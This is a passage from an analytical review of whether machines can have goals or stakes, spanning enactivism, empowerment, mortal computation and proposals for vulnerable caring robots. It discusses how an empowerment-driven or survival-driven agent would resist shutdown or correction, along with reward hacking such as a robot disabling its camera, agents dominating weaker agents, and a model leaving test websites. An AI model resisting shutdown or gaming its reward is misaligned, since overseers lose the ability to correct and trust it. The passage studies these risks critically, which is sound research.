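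Froese and Ziemke also require adaptivity, meaning that a system regulates what it does in relation to the limits of its own survival. This would exclude the flame, which does nothing to avoid a draught, but not a bacterium that swims away from a poison before the dose becomes fatal. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger before the battery runs out also acts in time. On this theory, it differs from the bacterium because a designer chose its battery limit, whereas the bacterium's limits come from the processes that keep it in existence.

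Some researchers in this tradition tie goals less closely to staying alive. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) considers whether a habit could count as a self in its own right, above the level of the organism. The paper extends robot models that work a little like Ashby's homeostat. When something distorts the robot's vision, activity in its artificial neurons leaves its normal range, and the connections change until the activity settles again. Such a robot could have a way of behaving to preserve, even though losing it would not kill the robot.

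Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look for standards of success and failure in how an agent's goals and skills fit together. One of their examples is a well-known mistake in which an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place reaches there again, even after watching someone hide it in another. They treat this as a breakdown in coordination between the infant's goals and its ways of acting, so the infant fails by its own standard. On that account, a machine might have goals if its skills and aims depended on each other in the right way.

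*Machine wanting* instead attributes goal-directedness to a structure in which a larger field directs a smaller entity inside it but leaves the entity some freedom to stray and return. The field could in principle be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate wanting, although physical containment may work better. The original communities therefore agree that current machines lack something, but disagree about whether a machine must be able to die to have it.

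### Does empowerment give a machine something to lose?

Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, asked whether empowerment could meet the enactivists' requirements, leaving open whether those requirements are enough for real intentions. They concluded that maximising empowerment cannot make a robot's existence fragile, but can help a robot whose existence is already fragile to maintain it.

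They proposed defining death as zero empowerment. Switching off a robot always reduces its empowerment to zero, because it can then do nothing to regain control. The definition also covers a robot whose parts all work but whose surroundings no longer respond to it. Energy level would not work as a definition, because someone can switch off a robot with a full battery.

A robot that keeps its empowerment above zero also keeps its ability to go on doing so. They found this circularity appealing and compared it with autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for systems that continually produce and maintain themselves.

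Adaptivity requires the robot to tell a bad situation from a worse one before it is too late. Guckelsberger and Salge give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind. The agent is either on the bridge or off it, with no injured state in between, but the edge is more dangerous than the middle. Suppose the agent has 2 bits of empowerment while it is on the bridge and none after a fall. If the wind has a 1% chance of blowing it off from the middle and a 20% chance from the edge, its average empowerment a moment later is 1.98 bits in the middle and 1.6 at the edge. An agent that maximises this average will keep to the middle, although nobody has told it that falling is bad.

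This answer is good on adaptivity but weaker on whose goal it is. Guckelsberger and Salge assume that the boundary between the robot and its world already exists, while an autopoietic system has to produce its own. They also accept that empowerment does not truly emerge from the robot if a designer writes it in, but they call it "sufficiently intrinsic" because it contains no task and depends only on the robot's own actions and sensors. An enactivist could reply that the designer might just as easily have put a minus sign in front of the formula, and the robot would then seek situations in which it could do nothing just as consistently.

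The definition of death also covers a temporary shutdown. Guckelsberger and Salge note that most robots suffer little harm while switched off, because their parts do not need constant repair. But a robot that is off cannot turn itself back on, so its empowerment is 0 even if its operator plans to restart it in a minute. They conclude that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to stop anyone from switching it off.

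### Tools that could not care less

Inman Harvey concludes, roughly, that current machines will never try to seize power because they have no goals of their own. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) distinguishes the techniques of AI from the way its developers have framed their problems. Ideas from cybernetics and artificial life helped to make deep learning possible, but developers have overwhelmingly used AI to make tools that have no agency or motives. Harvey therefore argues that the blame for any risk of robots taking over may lie entirely with the people who use them, because "the robots could not care less". Harvey also made this argument at the 2024 Artificial Life Conference.

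*meh bots* (2018), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, discusses a lecture in which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden similarly argued that robots would not take over because they do not care what happens. The blog's author agreed that no computer of the time had anything like human motivation, but thought Boden had not explained what makes human motives special or why a computer could never have them.

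Harvey's argument combines claims about motives and responsibility, and the one about responsibility is easier to accept. In Wiener's story of the automated bottle factory, the bankrupt owner is to blame, not the machines. But blaming the owner does not stop the machines from making bottles, and it is little help in predicting how often such accidents will happen.

### Motivation and hardware

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Alex Kiefer (2025) argues that an AI system can share human values only if it can value anything at all. Kiefer thinks this capacity requires something physical that no program running on an ordinary digital computer has.

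A digital computer treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small random changes in voltage make no difference. The computer can therefore run a program the same way every time, and another computer can run an exact copy. But Kiefer argues that in living things, random physical variation helps drive behaviour, and that what an animal knows and wants is inseparable from its body, so both end when the body dies. Kiefer calls information processing that cannot outlast its hardware "mortal computation", a term the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had popularised.

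Kiefer says a machine without real motivation is likely to engage in reward hacking, also called specification gaming. For example, a cleaning robot might turn off its camera to avoid seeing a mess. People can cheat in a similar way by taking drugs that stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, but they can also have reasons not to, and can gradually change their desires by changing their habits. A pure reward maximiser has no such reasons, so Kiefer expects it to cheat more as it becomes more capable.

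Reward hacking is weak evidence for this theory, because a mistake in the reward explains it just as well. The cleaning robot will score well by seeing nothing, whatever hardware it runs on. To support Kiefer's theory, someone would have to give the same flawed reward to a digital system and a "mortal" one and find that the mortal one cheated less. Kiefer argues from physics and philosophy and makes no such comparison. The argument also assumes that a trained system pursues its reward, and Turner has warned that training does not guarantee this. Addiction is common enough in people and animals to show that having a life to lose does not reliably prevent this kind of cheating.

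Kiefer considers homeostatic goals as a remedy and grants that a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser. Such goals could also make a system act as if it wanted to avoid its own destruction. But Kiefer thinks these goals are still rules in a digital program, so they do not give the system real motivation.

Even if Kiefer is right, a machine with real motivation would not necessarily be safe. Kiefer accepts that plankton would count as "deeply aligned" with people on this account, since both are genuine agents, even though they share no specific values. Sharing specific values would also require something like a shared culture and a similar history of learning. Kiefer recognises that machines with real motives might be self-interested, but argues that life is not fundamentally a drive to preserve one narrow self above all else.

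Kiefer doubts that today's systems will become successful schemers, because they lack the necessary motivation. Kiefer thinks the most serious immediate danger is that people will trust systems that only appear to be coherent agents and whose good behaviour may break down in new situations. Many alignment researchers share this worry without accepting any claims about entropy or hardware.

### Harm without a motive

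Jonas's torpedo has nothing at stake but can still sink a ship, which shows why many safety researchers are not reassured by a machine's lack of stakes. For the ship's crew, knowing whether the torpedo will correct its course when they turn is more useful than knowing that it does not care about them.

Enactivists use "goal" to mean a concern that belongs to the system itself, while safety researchers usually mean a tendency to bring about a result by different routes despite obstacles. A system can have that tendency without having any concerns. Froese and Ziemke say that the gap they describe might not matter for engineering, because they wanted AI that would help explain living minds. Their argument therefore does not predict that a system without concerns will be harmless.

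The theorems on power-seeking make no assumption about feelings either, and Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass a test without understanding it.

Language model evaluations from 2025 contain milder examples, such as the Qwen model that left Song and colleagues' test websites and GPT-4o mini's runaway additions in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's trials. Neither model had to care about anything to go wrong, and an operator would have had to deal with the results whether or not it cared.

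These cases do not show that a system without stakes would carry out a long and careful plan to gain power. An enactivist could say that such sustained effort requires a real concern. That would be an important prediction if it came with a clear limit on what systems without stakes can do, but the enactivist argument does not include one. However elaborate a machine's behavior became, an enactivist could still say that the machine had no goal of its own.

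### Machines with something to lose

Other researchers agree that current machines have nothing at stake and want to build ones that do. In a 2019 article, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed combining homeostasis with soft robotics as a basis for "feeling machines". A soft robot can tear or puncture, and sensors throughout its body could register the damage. Keeping itself intact would then be a practical problem for the robot and not just a number in its program.

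In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) makes a similar proposal, starting from a criticism of how people test AI. Sims argues that researchers judge an AI by tasks they have chosen, which have no relevance to the system itself, so the results reveal more about human intelligence than about the machine's. Sims suggests starting instead from "self-concern", a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its own continuation.

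Some artificial life researchers are interested in this idea. The ALIFE 2025 conference held a 90-minute workshop called "Mortal Agents in ALIFE" on 6 October. Its organisers, from Kyoto University, RIKEN and Japan's National Center of Neurology and Psychiatry, traced the subject to Ashby's homeostat and autopoiesis. The roboticist Minoru Asada gave the keynote, "Pain Towards Death or Survival". Other speakers discussed forgetting, simulated ecosystems and the connection between life and death in artificial systems.

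None of the talk titles mentioned safety or shutdown, but one artwork in the programme dealt with a related subject. The organisers asked participants to watch Takayuki Todo's *Dynamics of a Dog on a Leash* before the workshop. In this installation, a four-legged robot lunges at visitors and only a chain holds it back.

### From vulnerability to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, make the most ambitious case for giving machines stakes. Their co-authors include Damasio, Kiefer and Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment. They argue that a vulnerable, mortal machine could come to care for others, meaning that it would support their wellbeing and survival because of its own drives and not for an external reward. The argument goes as follows:

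1. The agent is part of its world, so events can damage its sensors, its motors and the system that chooses its actions.
2. Some states are terminal, meaning that no action leads out of them. The agent drifts towards these states unless it spends energy to avoid them, as when a battery runs down or a joint wears out.
3. An agent that is going to last must therefore work to stay away from terminal states. This is its homeostatic drive.
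4. The more control the agent has over its future, the better it can meet needs that have not yet arisen. It therefore has a reason to seek empowerment, which is zero in a terminal state.
5. Other agents affect what it can do, so over a long enough period it benefits from understanding them and helping them.
6. The agent comes to treat the survival of others as part of its own.

The first four steps restore much of what alignment researchers had removed from these ideas. The agent has a body again, its vital limits matter because it will stop working outside them, and empowerment again guides survival. Christov-Moore and colleagues also discuss how far ahead the agent should look. An agent that looked only a little way ahead would never sleep, because sleep temporarily reduces its control and leaves it more vulnerable. A longer view also explains why someone might save money and then spend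 it all on an operation.

An enactivist might still question these steps if the agent runs in a simulation. Christov-Moore and colleagues plan to study their ideas in simulated worlds first, and they suggest making an agent vulnerable there by, for example, adding noise to its sensors as damage builds up. They also acknowledge that in most simulations the experimenter decides arbitrarily what counts as a terminal state, and that reaching one often just starts the next episode. In that case the agent's "death" is one more label a designer has attached. Kiefer's own paper implies that no agent in a digital simulation has real motives, however its program defines death.

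The argument is weakest between the fifth and sixth steps, where it moves from needing others to caring for them. Suppose a robot cannot repair its own joints and depends on a mechanic. It has a reason to keep the mechanic healthy and nearby, but no reason to let the mechanic retire, and it might benefit from locking the mechanic in the workshop. If it later learns to repair itself, it loses its reason to help the mechanic.

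Christov-Moore and colleagues describe long-term empowerment as a "slippery slope toward other-regard". They say that the welfare of others becomes useful to an agent and could become part of what keeps it viable. But empowerment can also lead a stronger agent to dominate a weaker one, as happened with the two joined pendulums studied by Shah, Polani and colleagues. People would rely most on an AI's care if it had become much stronger than they were.

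Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that care could be a response to mortality, because an agent that helps others can extend its efforts beyond its own death. People value this, but if a machine's drive is to avoid its own terminal state, nothing that happens after that state can satisfy the drive. Evolution can explain why animals make sacrifices for their young, since the young carry their parents' genes, but a robot has no such link to the people around it unless someone creates one.

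Vulnerability alone cannot explain why some species evolved to care and others to exploit. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that organisms survive and care for one another in an unpredictable world, but ticks and tapeworms are just as vulnerable and mortal.

### What happens when agents share a need

The paper's February 2026 revision cites simulations that help identify what leads one agent to help another. In one set of experiments, two agents both had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents did not help when they could observe a partner's condition but their own drives did not depend on it. They helped only when their drives also included how far the partner was from balance. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as support for the idea that care comes from extending the self to include others.

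A simple example illustrates the difference. Suppose each of two agents needs 10 units of food. The first has 10, its partner has 6, and the first can hand over as much as it likes. It tries to make this drive as small as possible:

drive = (10 − own food)² + w × (10 − partner's food)²

The number w sets how much the partner's shortage counts.

| w | Food the agent gives away | Its own food afterwards | Partner's food afterwards |
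|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the agent may know exactly how hungry its partner is and still give nothing. The agents in the other rows give only because of w. The experiments therefore count against the claim that care follows from vulnerability, since the uncoupled agents were vulnerable too and did not help. They support the more modest claim that a designer can make an agent helpful by building other agents' needs into its drive. But Froese and Ziemke said that a term a designer adds to a formula could not give a machine a concern of its own.

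The coupling could instead be physical, as when two robots run on the same battery. To keep running, each would have to stop the other from wasting power, whatever objective its designer had written. This fits the enactivist view better, but each robot would be acting only out of self-interest, and the coupling would end as soon as one had its own battery.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite work on the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to maximize the variety of its future actions and states. Terminal states offer no variety, so the agent avoids them even without a reward for survival. It heads straight for food when its energy is low and behaves more variably when it is safe. In one simulation, an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a "pet" could move more.

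For example, suppose the agent has four possible moves while the pet sits in a closed room and can do only one thing. Together they have 4 × 1 = 4 possibilities, or 2 bits. If holding the door open leaves the agent with only two moves but gives the pet four, they have 2 × 4 = 8 possibilities, or 3 bits, so the agent holds the door.

This behavior looks altruistic, though nobody wrote a rule about helping pets. It happened only when the agent's description of the world included the pet's states, so it again depended largely on what the designer chose to include. The calculation also depends on variety rather than welfare, so an agent could have a similar reason to open a crate of loose balls, which can end up in many more arrangements on the floor.

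Coupling an AI's drive to people's needs would raise further problems. If the AI learns about distress from a camera or a microphone, it can lower its drive by switching off the sensor, much like the cleaning robot. It might also hold people to their healthy ranges against their wishes. Someone running a marathon is hot, thirsty and short of energy, and an AI that shared those deficits would have a reason to stop the race. Finally, w could be negative. The agent would then gain from its partner's hunger, as Guckelsberger and colleagues' game enemies gained from the player's loss of empowerment.

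### Is the survival drive itself the hazard?

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they reply that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake in it, may be more dangerous. They also think a vulnerable agent might accept correction more readily because it would share some human priorities.

Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that digital systems with a strong, biological kind of agency are a more plausible and immediate threat than superintelligence, and that they would not have to be very intelligent. Living things capture energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, while current AI systems pursue only goals that others assign. Giving a machine stakes would remove that difference. The 1988 computer virus that worried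 artificial life researchers is a small example of what reproduction can do without intelligence.

Almost any task gives an agent a reason to stay on, but a survival drive adds a reason that doesn't end when the task does. A robot that has to deliver a parcel may resist being switched off on the way, but has no reason to resist once it has delivered it. Its designer can also arrange for someone else to finish the delivery, so that the parcel still arrives if the robot is stopped. A robot whose aim is to keep itself running never finishes, and nobody else can do the job for it.

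Operators could make shutdown less threatening by storing the robot safely and reliably restarting it. This would help if the robot were driven to avoid permanent loss and trusted its operators. It would not help if the robot were driven by Guckelsberger and Salge's measure, because that measure gives every pause a score of 0. Nor would it help when the operators wanted to change the robot's drives or scrap it, which is when control matters most.

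Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that mortality would also make an agent careful. Breaking a glass jar is much harder to undo than taking off its lid. An agent that has learned how much damage irreversible changes can do should avoid drastic gambles, including some that would harm people. But the caution applies to the agent's own future, so the agent might have no reason to avoid destroying something that only other people need. It would also have a strong reason to resist permanent shutdown, which is about as irreversible as anything that could happen to it.

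They also expect an embodied agent to look after the world it depends on, but that world may not suit people. A robot needs electricity and spare parts, but not food or breathable air, and its joints would rust more slowly in dry air with little oxygen. Even creatures that share an environment can ruin it. In Pihlakas's gridworld, an agent that carefully regulated its own food level still used up the supply, and people who depend on fishing have often overfished.

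In the food-sharing example, a designer can separate concern for others from concern for oneself. If the designer deletes the first term of the drive, the agent tries only to meet its partner's needs and would hand over all 4 units. Christov-Moore and colleagues would probably object that such an agent could not understand what need is like, and that people would find its behaviour harder to predict than a fellow mortal's. The first objection is about whether the agent's care would be genuine, which matters for what kind of being it is but may not change what it does. The second is an empirical claim, and a vulnerable machine that depended on electricity and software updates might still seem quite alien.

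An agent without the survival term would still have a reason to survive, because it could not feed its partner if it stopped working. But it could accept a shutdown when someone else was ready to feed the partner. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving coupled agents an off-switch they could disable, and comparing agents with and without a survival drive. The simulations that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite measured whether agents helped each other, so they leave open whether a caring agent with its own life to protect would let anyone turn it off.
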